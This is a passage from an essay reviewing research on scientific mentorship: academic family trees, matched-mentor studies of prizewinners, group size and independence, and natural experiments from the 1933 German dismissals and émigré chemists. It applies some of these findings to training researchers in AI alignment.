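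The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral one. For each additional person per decade that the postdoctoral mentor trained, the trainee's odds of staying in research rose by about 9 per cent. Liénard and colleagues checked whether trainees' choices could explain this, and found that moving to a more prolific mentor or into a thriving subfield made no measurable difference to their odds. But these checks could not detect trainees who were already good at combining ideas and therefore sought a second mentor in another field.

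Youyou and Feng (2025), in *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science*, describe a newer analysis of about 45,000 careers as one of the few attempts to use data to characterise a successful postdoctoral period.

*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined the effect of having more than one doctoral supervisor, using data on 95,502 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry who graduated between 1946 and 1999. With each additional supervisor, the odds that a student would never train anyone fell by about 28 per cent. Among those in a position to train others, each additional supervisor raised the expected number of protégés by about 29 per cent. Stronger students may have attracted more supervisors, but Wuestman and colleagues think this had little effect on the results because they controlled for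 the supervisors' own success.

They then examined the 9,296 students who had exactly two supervisors, to see whether it helped if the two came from different intellectual traditions. They counted the steps between the supervisors through their nearest common ancestor in the family tree, and defined diversity as

diversity = 1 − 1 / (number of steps).

If one supervisor trained the other, the distance is one step and the diversity is 0. If the same person trained both, the distance is two steps and the diversity is 0.5. Supervisors with no common ancestor have a diversity of 1, as did about 44 per cent of the pairs.

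Going from 0 to 1 raised the odds of training nobody by about 13 per cent, and raised the expected number of protégés by 7 per cent among those in a position to train others. The two effects roughly cancel, so the average number of protégés hardly changes for a typical student who graduated in the 1980s, but more people end up with none and more with many. Wuestman and colleagues describe diverse supervision as a high-risk, high-gain strategy, though on these figures both the added risk and the added gain are modest.

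The two studies disagree about diversity, which improved the chances of staying in research only for the life scientists. One reason may be how they measured it. In Liénard and colleagues' data, mentors further apart in the family tree did less similar work, but the correlation was weak (about −0.19), so two supervisors with no common ancestor may still work on the same thing. The life scientists also learned from their mentors one after the other, whereas a student with two supervisors has to satisfy both at once. Researchers who train in an older science and then move into alignment are more like the life scientists in this respect.

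### Families of Nobel laureates

Family trees of laureates seem to show that great scientists descend academically from one another. *The Nobel Family* (2023) connects 696 Nobel laureates in a single tree. Tol's *Rise of the Kniesians* (2020) places 82 of the 87 economics laureates in one tree, whose most central professor is the nineteenth-century economist Karl Knies.

Membership of a large academic family tree means little, because most scientists belong to one. Every scientist had at least one teacher, and there were few professors in the seventeenth century, so lines traced backwards soon meet. Wuestman and colleagues found that since 1822 a single connected tree had contained the large majority of scientists in the Mathematics Genealogy Project. The nearest common ancestor of 668 Nobel laureates is Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor in Basel. He is best known for opposing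 the use of empirical evidence in medicine, so the laureates probably did not inherit their methods from him.

Direct links between teachers and students are more informative. *The Nobel Family* lists 360 pairs in which both teacher and student won a Nobel Prize, 255 of them in the same discipline. Laureates have significantly more laureates among their academic ancestors and students than other scientists do, according to a network analysis cited in *Mentorship, memory, and honor*. But Zuckerman's interviews had already shown that future laureates and their teachers choose each other carefully. Tol cites the argument that laureates' students succeed mainly because able students match with able teachers, receive good training and compete with one another. A family tree cannot show how much each of these causes contributes.

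### Mentors who would later win prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate them by matching mentors rather than students, because they had no direct measure of the students' initial ability. They studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017.

They began with mentors who later won a scientific prize. For each one they found other mentors with very similar records who did not win. The mentors in a group were alike on 11 traits:

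- discipline, gender and year of first publication
- number of papers, citations, h-index (a combined measure of papers and citations) and the average standing of the journals they published in
- number of students, number of co-authors, research topics and the rank of their university

Ma and colleagues matched the mentors year by year, from their first publications until the future winner's prize. They reasoned that equally distinguished mentors attract equally able students. If the future prizewinners' students later did better, the likely cause was some ability the mentors had that the record did not show, such as skill in doing and presenting prizewinning research. The mentors must have had this ability before winning the prize, so students could have learned it.

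The table shows how much more likely the future prizewinners' protégés were to succeed than the other mentors' protégés. For the second column of figures, Ma and colleagues included only future prizewinners' students who graduated at least ten years before the prize, when the students could hardly have foreseen it.

| Outcome for the protégé | Raw ratio | Raw ratio, graduated at least ten years before the prize | Ratio in the regression |
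|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Joined the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Had high citation impact | 1.8 | 2.0 | – |

The regression compares protégés within matched groups and also adjusts for other differences between them, including their own citations, their number of co-authors and whether their mentor belonged to the Academy. The ratios are much smaller as a result. Given sampling error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9 for prizes, and from barely above 1 to 2 for Academy election.

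Neither the raw ratios nor the regression clearly gives the right estimate of the mentors' effect. The raw ratios include every difference between the two groups, whatever its cause. The regression controls for the students' citations, but if good mentors help students write papers that others cite, it may understate what the mentors contributed.

### Hidden selection

Ma and colleagues checked their assumption that the two groups of students were equally able. The groups took first jobs at universities of almost identical rank, with about 5 per cent of each group going to the top tier and about 65 per cent to the second. They later trained similar numbers of students. Intelligence scores for a sample, taken from Mensa data, did not differ significantly between the groups. The intelligence check is weak if the scores came from Mensa members, because Mensa only admits people who score in the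 top 2 per cent.

For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' protégés trailed the others, with fewer papers and co-authors and an average of about 28 citations a year, compared with 37. After that they moved ahead. Ma and colleagues see them as late bloomers and think the slow start makes the result more convincing, since an early lead usually grows.

The slow start could also mean that the groups differed from the beginning. Some students already prefer deep problems that take years to solve, and they may seek out mentors who work on such problems. They would publish less at first and look no better to the universities that hired them, but win more prizes later, which matches the data. A mentor who taught ordinary students to prefer deep problems would produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the study whether mentors passed on their research taste or shared taste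 brought mentors and protégés together.

To see how strong this selection would have to be, suppose that 5 per cent of the matched mentors' students are exceptional, and that an exceptional student is twenty times as likely to win a prize as any other. If 16 per cent of the future prizewinners' students were exceptional, those students as a group would win about 2.1 times as many prizes as the matched mentors' students, even if their mentors taught them nothing special. Nearly half would have to be exceptional to produce the raw ratio of 5.2. Hidden selection could therefore easily explain the regression's ratio, but it would have to be very strong to explain the raw one.

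Selection on this scale is possible because mentors see things that databases do not record. *The effect of trainee career intentions on mentor's interest in the trainee* describes how much discretion life-science mentors have. Informal conversations before any application can decide whether someone enters the field. Natural experiments such as the dismissals of 1933 offer better evidence.

If future prizewinners had a special skill, it should have shown in their own work. To look for it, Tian, Huang and colleagues, including Ma and Uzzi, compared 4,470 prizewinners with non-winners who had matching records of papers and citations (*Quantifying the Innovativeness of Celebrated Scientists and Their Embeddedness in Collaboration Networks*, 2024). They measured how unusual each paper's combination of earlier work was, how much it combined a topic's oldest and newest ideas, and how many disciplines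 it drew on.

On the first two measures, winners and non-winners looked alike until a year or two before the prize. The winners were always more interdisciplinary, but only slightly. Protégés who graduated at least ten years before the prize therefore trained under mentors whose papers were hardly more original than those of non-winners. This is some evidence against a hidden skill, although reference lists may not show whether a scientist chose an important problem or explained the answer well. The gap in originality widened after the prize, perhaps because winning changed the scientists' opportunities.

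### Sponsorship

The protégés' advantage could also come partly from their mentors nominating and voting for them. Excluding students who graduated within ten years of the mentor's prize does not rule this out, because the mentor can also nominate older students.

Ma and colleagues' regressions contain a hint of sponsorship. Having a future prizewinner as a mentor multiplied the odds of winning a prize by 2.1, while having a mentor in the Academy multiplied them by about 1.5. For election to the Academy, where existing members choose new ones, the figures were 1.4 for a future prizewinner and 2.1 for an Academy member. Each honour was most strongly associated with having a mentor who held the same kind of honour. Sponsorship would produce this pattern, but mentors might also teach students to do the sort of work that a particular body values.

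A similar pattern appears among biomedical academicians in China. Of the 284 described in *Characteristics and structural imbalances of biomedical academicians in China*, 81 had a supervisor who was also an academician. Those 81 were elected at an average age of 56.2, compared with 58.2 for the others. This is consistent with sponsorship, but the two-year difference is small. The comparison also leaves out everyone who was never elected, so it cannot show whether having an academician as a supervisor makes election more likely.

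Citations provide a partial check because they require no nomination, and Ma and colleagues excluded citations to papers that mentor and protégé had written together. The future prizewinners' protégés were 1.8 times as likely to have high citation impact, a much smaller advantage than the 5.2 for prizes. Sponsorship may explain part of this difference, but even without it, a modest advantage in average quality leads to a larger one at the extremes, where prizes are won. The citation result suggests that the protégés' advantage was real and probably smaller than their prizes imply.

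### Large groups and small ones

A successful mentor often has many students, who must share the mentor's time. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) covers 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It defines a student's group as everyone who graduated under the same mentor within five years before or after the student. The largest quarter of groups in each year are called big and the smallest quarter small. It counts a student as having survived if he or she trained at least one person in the next 25 years.

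In the 1990s, students from big groups were 30 to 40 per cent less likely to survive in academia than students from small ones. The difference remained after Xing and colleagues matched students on characteristics such as their early publications and their mentor's record. Students whose mentors published a lot were also less likely to survive. Among the students who survived, those from big groups trained more people and received more citations than those from small groups.

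In chemistry and physics, students who graduated from big groups between 1990 and 1995 were more likely than those from small groups to train more than about five people, even when Xing and colleagues counted the students who had dropped out. This is evidence against the idea that big groups produce better survivors only by driving out everyone except the strongest. Driving people out can raise the average of those who remain, but it cannot increase the number who do very well. The big groups must have either improved some of their students or admitted better ones. In neuroscience, big groups had no such advantage.

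Contact with the mentor seems to have mattered more in big groups. Survivors of big groups had written more papers with their mentors during training than the students who dropped out, but in small groups there was little difference. Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains this. Mentors with many students may also have given most of their time to those already doing best.

### Leaving the mentor's topic

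Ma and colleagues found that protégés did best when they became independent. Protégés were more likely to win prizes, enter the Academy and become stars in their field if they worked on different topics from their mentors, and less likely if they wrote a larger share of their papers with them. Mentors may not see it this way. In an earlier study that Ma and colleagues cite, 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés, and overwhelmingly chose people whose careers closely resembled their own.

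Part of this finding may be a result of success. Five papers written with a mentor are half the output of a protégé who leaves research after ten papers, but 2.5 per cent of the output of one who goes on to write 200. Successful scientists also have more time to move to new topics. Ma and colleagues allowed for protégés' citations and number of co-authors, but their regression did not include the number of papers.

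Protégés can also become too independent of their mentors. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, studied about 80,000 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, each with at least 20 papers. They linked two papers if a later paper cited both, and measured how many links separated a protégé's papers from the mentor's. Citations rose with distance up to a moderate level, then fell. The pattern held in all three fields, and when they measured distance by comparing the papers' text.

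The most successful protégés tended to start with topics that were a sideline for their mentor, then add new ones. Xing and colleagues give the example of the anatomist Giuseppe Levi, whose students Salvador Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini moved into different fields and all won Nobel Prizes.

In chemistry, about 37 per cent of protégés earned more citations than their mentor in the mentor's side topics but fewer in the main ones, while only about 1 per cent did the reverse. This is weaker evidence for choosing a sideline than it looks, because Xing and colleagues defined side topics as those in which the mentor had published relatively little, which made the mentor easier to beat there. Their main results also cover only people with careers of at least 30 years. They leave out anyone who became independent early, failed and left research, which probably makes independence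 look safer than it is.

*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) helps to settle the order of cause and effect because it measured protégés' behaviour before their results. The study followed 239,931 pairs of mentors and protégés in the biosciences and counted papers in about 6,800 highly cited journals during and after training. It counted the three years after graduation as training because doctoral work is often published late.

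Students who worked closely with their mentor tended to publish more papers in these journals during training and fewer afterwards. Among students who later published any such papers, those with a joint share 10 percentage points higher (60 instead of 50 per cent, for example) published about 4 per cent fewer a year over the next five years. The chance of publishing any was only about a tenth of a percentage point lower. Zeng and colleagues measured the share before the later papers appeared, so a long career could not have lowered it. Independence therefore still seems to help when the share is measured this way, but much less than Ma and colleagues' results suggest.

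Zeng and colleagues also tested whether researchers should leave their old topics quickly. They measured what share of their training topics and co-authors researchers kept in the first three years after training. For each additional 10 per cent of topics they kept, researchers published about 4 per cent more papers in years four to ten. For each additional 10 per cent of co-authors, they published about 5 per cent more.

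Breaking away from their training immediately therefore seems to reduce the number of papers researchers publish in well-cited journals, though this measure favours popular topics.

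## The dismissals of 1933: students who lost their teachers

Comparisons of matched mentors cannot rule out that abler students chose better mentors. When the Nazi government dismissed professors across Germany in 1933, doctoral students lost teachers they had already chosen. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to measure how much a strong department contributes to its students' careers. In related work, he studied the professors who kept their posts and the long-run output of whole departments.

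### The law of April 1933

The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, passed on 7 April 1933, forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" to retire. A further decree applied this to anyone with a Jewish parent or grandparent. The law also expelled all members of the Communist Party and let the government dismiss people whose political past it distrusted. Most German professors were civil servants, and additional ordinances extended the law to university teachers who were not.

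At first the law exempted people who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Many scholars who qualified left anyway, including Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician in Berlin. The government withdrew the exemptions in 1935.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* reports that most civil servants kept their jobs, and that the Prussian justice administration lost about 6 per cent of its officials. Universities lost a larger share. According to a 1937 count, 1,111 of 7,266 university researchers, about 15 per cent, were dismissed in 1933 and 1934. Waldinger counted 41 dismissals among 224 mathematics professors, or 18 per cent, using "professor" for anyone with the right to lecture at a university.

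About four-fifths of the dismissed mathematicians were Jewish. A historian told the History News Network in *Historian discusses new book on an academic exodus that saved lives* that mathematics had long attracted many Jewish scholars, mainly because many other German professions had kept Jews out. The dismissed mathematicians were younger than their colleagues, averaging 43 years old instead of 50, and much more productive. They had written 31 per cent of the mathematics professors' articles in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, and those articles had received 47 per cent of the citations.

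### Göttingen

The University of Göttingen lost more mathematicians than any other university. Carl Friedrich Gauss, Bernhard Riemann and David Hilbert had all worked there, and American mathematicians regularly went there to study. One of them, Saunders Mac Lane, recalled in *Mathematics at Göttingen under the Nazis* that the institute in 1931 had a small but superb faculty with many young members, an ample library, and a new building paid for by the Rockefeller Foundation.

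In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed ten of Göttingen's 17 mathematics professors. They included Richard Courant, who later founded a mathematical institute at New York University, and the logician Paul Bernays. In a well-known story, the education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked Hilbert at a banquet in 1934 how mathematics at Göttingen was doing without its Jewish influence. Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more. Undark's *A Math Lesson From Hitler's Germany* (2017) calls the story folklore and says its details vary. If Hilbert did say this, he was exaggerating, since the government had not dismissed the other seven professors.

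Mac Lane took his doctorate at Göttingen in 1934. According to *Mister Mathematics*, his supervisors were Hermann Weyl and Bernays. He went on to teach at Harvard, but he had arrived at Göttingen two years before the dismissals, and one student's success doesn't show what the others lost. Measuring that loss requires comparing many students before and after 1933, at departments that lost professors and departments that did not.

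### Measuring the loss to each department

Waldinger measured a professor's quality by the articles the professor published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932. He added up the citations each article received in the 50 years after publication and divided the total by eight, the number of publication years covered. A professor with two articles, cited ten and six times, scored (10 + 6) / 8 = 2. A department's quality was the average score of its professors. Waldinger used only work published before 1933 so that the dismissals could not affect the scores.

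A dismissal could raise or lower this average. Suppose three professors score 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2. The average falls to 1.5 if the strongest leaves and rises to 2.5 if the weakest does.

| Mathematics department | Professors at the start of 1933 | Dismissed in 1933–34 | Average quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 17 | 10 | fell by more than half |
| Breslau | 6 | 3 | fell by more than half |
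| Berlin | 13 | 5 | fell by more than half |
| Leipzig | 8 | 2 | fell by less than half |
| Aachen (technical university) | 7 | 3 | rose |
| Cologne | 6 | 2 | rose |
| Hamburg | 8 | 0 | unchanged |
| Munich | 9 | 0 | unchanged |

Across the country, 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Among the other 18, average quality fell in seven, rose in ten and stayed the same in one. These differences make the dismissals a useful natural experiment, because students who graduated in the same year under the same government had experienced very different changes in their teachers.

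Most of the dismissed professors' chairs also stayed empty for years. Universities struggled to find suitable replacements, and the states did not want to pay a new professor's salary as well as his predecessor's pension, so universities could fill a chair only if the dismissed professor gave up his pension rights. The dismissed professors could not easily continue supervising either. Most emigrated almost immediately, the largest group eventually settling in the United States, and those who stayed could no longer use university resources.

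### What happened to the students

Waldinger studied all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Renate Tobies had compiled their biographies from university archives for the German Mathematical Association. All of them had finished their careers by the time of his study, so he could measure their lifetime achievements.

Twenty-five per cent of graduates from the ten best departments became full professors, compared with 12 per cent from the other departments. Selection could explain this gap, because outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates.

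To remove the effect of selection, Waldinger looked at how outcomes changed within each department. Suppose that at a department with dismissals, the share of students who published their dissertations in a leading journal fell from 30 per cent before 1933 to 15 per cent afterwards. If the share at departments without dismissals fell from 20 to 16 per cent, then 4 of the 15 points probably reflect changes that affected the whole country, and the other 11 are the estimated effect of the dismissals.

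Waldinger's full model applies the same reasoning to all 33 departments at once:

outcome = *a* × faculty quality + *b* × students per professor + student's traits + year effect + department effect + error.

The year effect removes anything that changed for all students at once, such as a national policy. The department effect removes anything constant about a department, such as Göttingen's appeal to gifted students. The traits are sex and whether the student was foreign, and the error is what remains unexplained.

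Something else, such as a better laboratory, might still have affected both faculty quality and students' outcomes. Waldinger therefore first estimated how much the dismissals alone had changed each department's faculty quality and number of students per professor, then used only those changes to explain the students' outcomes.

The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more faculty quality, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely quality varied.

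| Student's outcome | Average for all 690 | Effect of one standard deviation more quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any work cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is a little over half the average in the same row, which is large for students who had already been admitted to doctoral study. Seventy per cent of the students had no citations and 3 per cent had more than a hundred, so a few stars could have produced the effect on lifetime citations on their own. But good departments also raised the share of students with any citations, which shows that they helped less exceptional students too.

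### What could undermine the result

The method assumes that, without the dismissals, outcomes at the affected departments would have followed the same trend as elsewhere. The department effects allow for the dismissals mostly hitting large, strong departments. The estimates would still be biased if Göttingen had already been declining, or if something else had harmed its students after 1933. Waldinger reports several checks showing that trends were the same before the dismissals, but no check can show directly what would have happened afterwards without them.

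The government's persecution of Jewish students could have made the loss of teachers look more harmful than it was, if those students were concentrated in departments with many Jewish professors. Waldinger's data did not record religion, so he treated every student who emigrated between 1933 and 1945 as Jewish. There were only a few such graduates each year, and leaving them out did not change the results.

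Students' movements between universities could also matter, since the average student changed university about once and some 30 per cent did so at least twice. After 1933 gifted students had less reason to go to Göttingen, so those who went there later may already have been weaker. But a dissertation took about three years, and most people who graduated by 1936 had probably settled in a department before the dismissals began. This selection would therefore mainly affect the last two years of graduates.

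Students whose supervisors the government had branded enemies may also have looked politically suspect. They could have lost a chance at a professorship, and with it the time to write papers that others would cite, even if they were trained just as well. This would affect the results for careers more than the results for dissertations, although editors might also have been wary of publishing their work.

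Losing any teacher partway through their work could also have harmed the students. But disruption alone would have harmed students just as much in departments that lost weaker professors, and Waldinger's estimates depend on students doing worse where the departing professors were better. Losing a leading mathematician may still have been more disruptive than losing an obscure one, so he cannot completely remove the effect of disruption.

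The data also leave out anyone who gave up a doctorate after losing a supervisor. If many did, the dismissals harmed students more than the estimates suggest. The sample is also small, averaging about 43 graduates a year across 33 departments. Faculty quality fell by more than half in only three departments, Göttingen, Berlin and Breslau, so the estimates depend heavily on what happened to their students.

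### Professors who lost their colleagues

In the working paper *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) asked whether the dismissals also harmed established scientists who stayed. He followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. Physics and chemistry each lost about 13 per cent of their professors. If good colleagues make scientists more productive, those who lost strong colleagues should have published less than those who lost none.

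Waldinger found that neither the number nor the quality of the colleagues lost had an effect on the productivity of the scientists who remained. A physicist might learn little from most other physicists, so he also looked at people in the same specialty, such as the theoretical physicists in one department, and again found no effect. The journal version, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), concludes that even very good scientists did not affect the productivity of their local colleagues.

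Scientists who lost a co-author of average quality, by contrast, became about 13 per cent less productive in physics and 16.5 per cent less productive in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced productivity further. The loss had an effect only if the two had published together in the four years before the dismissal. An earlier draft, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008), also included a separate count of papers written without the dismissed partner. Scientists who had lost a very good co-author published fewer of these too, so the decline was not limited to joint papers. Mathematicians rarely published together, so Waldinger could not test whether losing a co-author affected them in the same way.

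The scientists who stayed may also have benefited from the dismissals because they had fewer rivals for posts and money. This advantage could have offset a real loss from missing colleagues. Waldinger looked for such effects and found that the dismissals were unrelated to changes in incentives or to the number of committed Nazis in a department. Changes in funding were also unlikely to explain his results. His data end five years after the dismissals, so they would not show a decline that took longer to appear among those who stayed.

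### Why newcomers depended more on their department

The same departures harmed students but left professors' work unchanged. An abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the difference to networks. Professors already had colleagues elsewhere. German scientists moved and wrote to each other often, so a professor at Göttingen could discuss his work with someone in Hamburg. A doctoral student who knew nobody outside the university depended on the people there.

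The co-author results suggest that the closeness of a collaboration may matter more than distance. Both students and professors became less productive when they lost someone who worked closely with them on a problem. A student's supervisor was nearly always in the same department, while a professor's close partners often worked at other universities. Waldinger did not test this interpretation directly, and the evidence for students comes from mathematics, where few people wrote papers together.

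Some of the difference may arise because he tracked the students' success for the rest of their careers but the professors' for only a few years. The students were also still learning to choose problems and judge results, which the professors had learned long before. Experienced mathematicians can work for years on problems they already have.

The difference between students and professors suggests that newcomers to alignment need to be near good researchers more than experienced people do. Experienced researchers could spread out across organisations and keep working with distant partners. But many alignment mentors are new to the field and may not have wide networks yet, so some of them probably resemble Waldinger's students more than his professors. The dismissals also took place in a mature field, where citations were a reasonable guide to the best teachers, and alignment has no equally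 good way to identify them.

### Scientists and buildings

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the roles of people and of facilities such as laboratories and libraries in university departments. Waldinger used the dismissals, which removed scientists, and Allied bombing during the Second World War, which destroyed university buildings. Both happened for reasons that had little to do with the departments' research.

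Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did the most damage because stars attract other successful scientists.

The role of stars helps reconcile this result with the professors' unchanged productivity. The scientists who stayed could work as well as before while their department declined, because it had lost the work of those who left and became less attractive to strong successors. At Göttingen, the dismissals left the new building and ample library in place, but the department lost most of the people who had drawn students and visitors.

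Losing 10 per cent of the scientists is not equivalent to losing 10 per cent of the buildings. The dismissed scientists were better than average, and a university could not replace John von Neumann, the most cited mathematician in Germany by Waldinger's measure, the way it could rebuild a lecture hall.

Equipment may also matter more now than it did in the 1940s. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less for a long time afterwards. The bombed departments may have recovered because ordinary buildings are easier to replace than specialised equipment.

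### Which part of a good department mattered

Waldinger measures quality by average citations, and professors with many citations probably differed from others in several useful ways. They may have chosen better problems for their students, or noticed sooner when a proof was going wrong. They knew more people, and their letters of recommendation carried more weight. They also attracted other gifted students, who could teach one another. When a department lost such professors, its students lost all of these advantages at once, so the dismissals cannot show how much each one mattered.

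Waldinger included the number of students per professor in his model, and he told Times Higher Education in *A lesson from history* (2010) that the harm could not be explained by the remaining professors having too many students. The same article reports that the worst-affected students were those who had studied under highly cited professors. This could be because supervision itself matters, or because famous supervisors help their students by recommending them.

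The four outcomes help only a little in separating the effects of teaching from those of patronage. Recommendations can affect who becomes a professor, and perhaps whose dissertation a leading journal accepts. They have less direct influence on citations over the next 30 years, which also rose with faculty quality. But a professorship gives a mathematician time to write papers that others will cite, so early patronage could raise later citations.

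Drawing on his results, Waldinger told Times Higher Education that the best way to foster excellent research is to have large doctoral programmes at a few high-quality universities. His study supports placing students with strong researchers, but it gives much less support for making the programmes large, since each professor would then supervise more students unless the university also hired more professors. Xing and colleagues found high dropout in large groups, which is a reason to avoid increasing the number of students per professor.

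The dismissals also show the effect of losing good teachers, and gaining them may not have an equal and opposite effect. In the ten departments where average quality rose, it rose only because weaker professors had left, and no student gained a new teacher. Evidence on what a strong newcomer adds has to come from the places where the dismissed scientists went.

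## Émigré scientists and the fields that received them

Many of the scientists whom the Nazis dismissed went on to work in the United States, and economists have found that Americans then patented more in the émigré chemists' fields. Sixty years later, several hundred mathematicians came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed, and American mathematicians who worked on the same topics published less. Who came was not random in either case, so the comparison has to start with how the scholars left.

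### Which dismissed scholars escaped

*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the careers of 1,370 academics of Jewish origin, in every discipline, who lost their posts in Germany. By January 1939, 74 per cent had emigrated, compared with 31 per cent of all German Jews. By 1945 the figures were 81 and 51 per cent. The Nazis murdered about 6 per cent of the academics or drove them to their deaths. Most of those who escaped settled in the United States or Britain.

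Becker and colleagues tested whether scholars who left early helped others follow. For each academic, they counted the Jewish colleagues who worked in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 and emigrated by the start of 1935. The average was about 11. An academic with ten more such colleagues was 5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939.

Scholars with many early émigrés among their colleagues might also have been better known or readier to move. Becker and colleagues therefore compared scholars who had worked in the same departments in slightly different years and so had slightly different colleagues. They also used the temporary exemptions in the 1933 law, since a colleague without an exemption had to look for work abroad sooner, for reasons unrelated to the scholar whose chances they were measuring. The estimate hardly changed.

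Early émigrés generally drew colleagues to their own destinations and away from others, and recent colleagues helped about twice as much as earlier ones. The mathematician Richard Courant, for example, left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and moved to New York University. He secured his former colleague Fritz John a temporary post at Cambridge, then a permanent one at the University of Kentucky, and later brought him to New York. Personal contacts still matter to scientists who leave their country. CISRus' *Russian Scientists in the USA* (2025), based on 32 long interviews, reports that most of those who left received invitations through colleagues abroad.

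Contacts mattered more in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences and medicine. Becker and colleagues suggest that outsiders find it harder to judge quality from a list of publications in the humanities and social sciences, so they rely more on a former colleague's word. Alignment may be similar, since experienced researchers barely agree on which proposals are good. A field that hires on personal recommendation will mostly get people its members already know, and may miss equally good people without contacts.

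### German chemists and American patents

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studies chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent, which makes patents a reasonable measure of their output. The émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, by contrast, did secret work that they rarely patented. Of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of those 93 went on to work in the United States.

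The US Patent Office sorts inventions into technology classes, such as electrolysis. Moser and colleagues found 166 classes in which at least one of the 535 chemists received an American patent between 1920 and 1970. In 60 of these, at least one of those chemists was an émigré to the United States. In the other 106, which served as the comparison group, the only chemists from the 535 with patents were those who had not emigrated to the United States. Because German chemists were active in both groups, the comparison accounts for any general growth in the fields where German chemistry was strong. Moser and colleagues then counted the patents of American inventors in each class, excluding the émigrés' own.

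| Average per class per year | 60 émigré classes | 106 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Patents by American inventors, 1920–32 | 149 | 218 |
| Patents by American inventors, 1933–70 | 287 | 249 |
| Americans patenting in the class for the first time, 1920–32 | 116 | 175 |
| Americans patenting in the class for the first time, 1933–70 | 179 | 163 |

Annual patenting rose by 138 patents in the émigré classes and by 30 in the comparison classes, a difference of 108. The difference fell to 75 after Moser and colleagues allowed for the age of each class, patenting by foreigners and agreements between companies to pool their patents. Those 75 patents equal 31 per cent of the average for the comparison classes.

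Émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to boom anyway. To account for this, Moser and colleagues used the patent classes in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, before any of them could have chosen topics with a future in America in mind. After 1933, Americans patented about 58 more inventions a year in those classes than in the rest. But those classes were only about 34 percentage points more likely than others to have an émigré working in them, because many of the dismissed chemists went elsewhere or stopped patenting. If the whole gain of 58 came through this 34-point difference, the effect of having an émigré in a class was 58 / 0.34, or about 170 patents a year, a rise of 71 per cent.

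This instrumental variable estimate is much less precise than the first, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 25 to 120 per cent. Moser and colleagues think the estimate is larger than the first because the United States did not get the best chemists or put those it did get in the best fields. Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent chemists, and antisemitism kept many émigrés out of the most promising parts of American chemistry.

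The émigré classes started out about a third smaller than the others, so part of their growth may have been catching up. Yearly estimates show no sign that their trends differed before 1933. But when Moser and colleagues let each class continue on its own earlier trend, many of the later yearly differences were no longer statistically significant.

The effect also seems too large for the 26 professors to have caused alone. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 3,000 patents a year, allowing for patents that fall into more than one class, whereas the professors together received about ten a year at their peak. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields indicate where a larger group of émigrés worked. They traced 34 younger chemists who also moved to the United States and patented mostly in the same classes. The 31 per cent therefore probably measures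 the effect of this larger group.

### Where the extra patents came from

Moser and colleagues also followed 210,410 American inventors who had a patent in one of the 166 classes before 1933. After 1933, those who had worked mostly in the émigrés' fields had a 1.5 per cent chance of patenting in any given year, against 1.3 per cent for those who had worked mostly in other fields. Once Moser and colleagues allowed for the stage of each inventor's career, the first group did slightly worse, so the arrival of the émigrés did not make established inventors more productive.

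New people accounted for the growth. About 58 more Americans a year entered each émigré class than otherwise would have, an increase of 35 per cent. Three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so most had not moved from a neighbouring part of chemistry.

Some of these newcomers worked directly with the émigrés. Forty-seven people shared a patent with one. Between them they had 8 patents in the 166 classes before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them without an émigré co-inventor. Another 154 people shared patents with these 47, and they too shifted towards the émigrés' fields. The two groups look like the start of several research lineages, although the jump from 8 to 568 greatly exaggerates what the émigrés contributed, because anyone who shared a patent with an émigré was by definition active in the émigré's field after he or she arrived.

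These findings fit Waldinger's results for Germany. Established scientists there who lost good colleagues published as much as before, but doctoral students who lost good teachers did much worse. In both countries, the movement of senior scientists mainly affected people at the start of their careers.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

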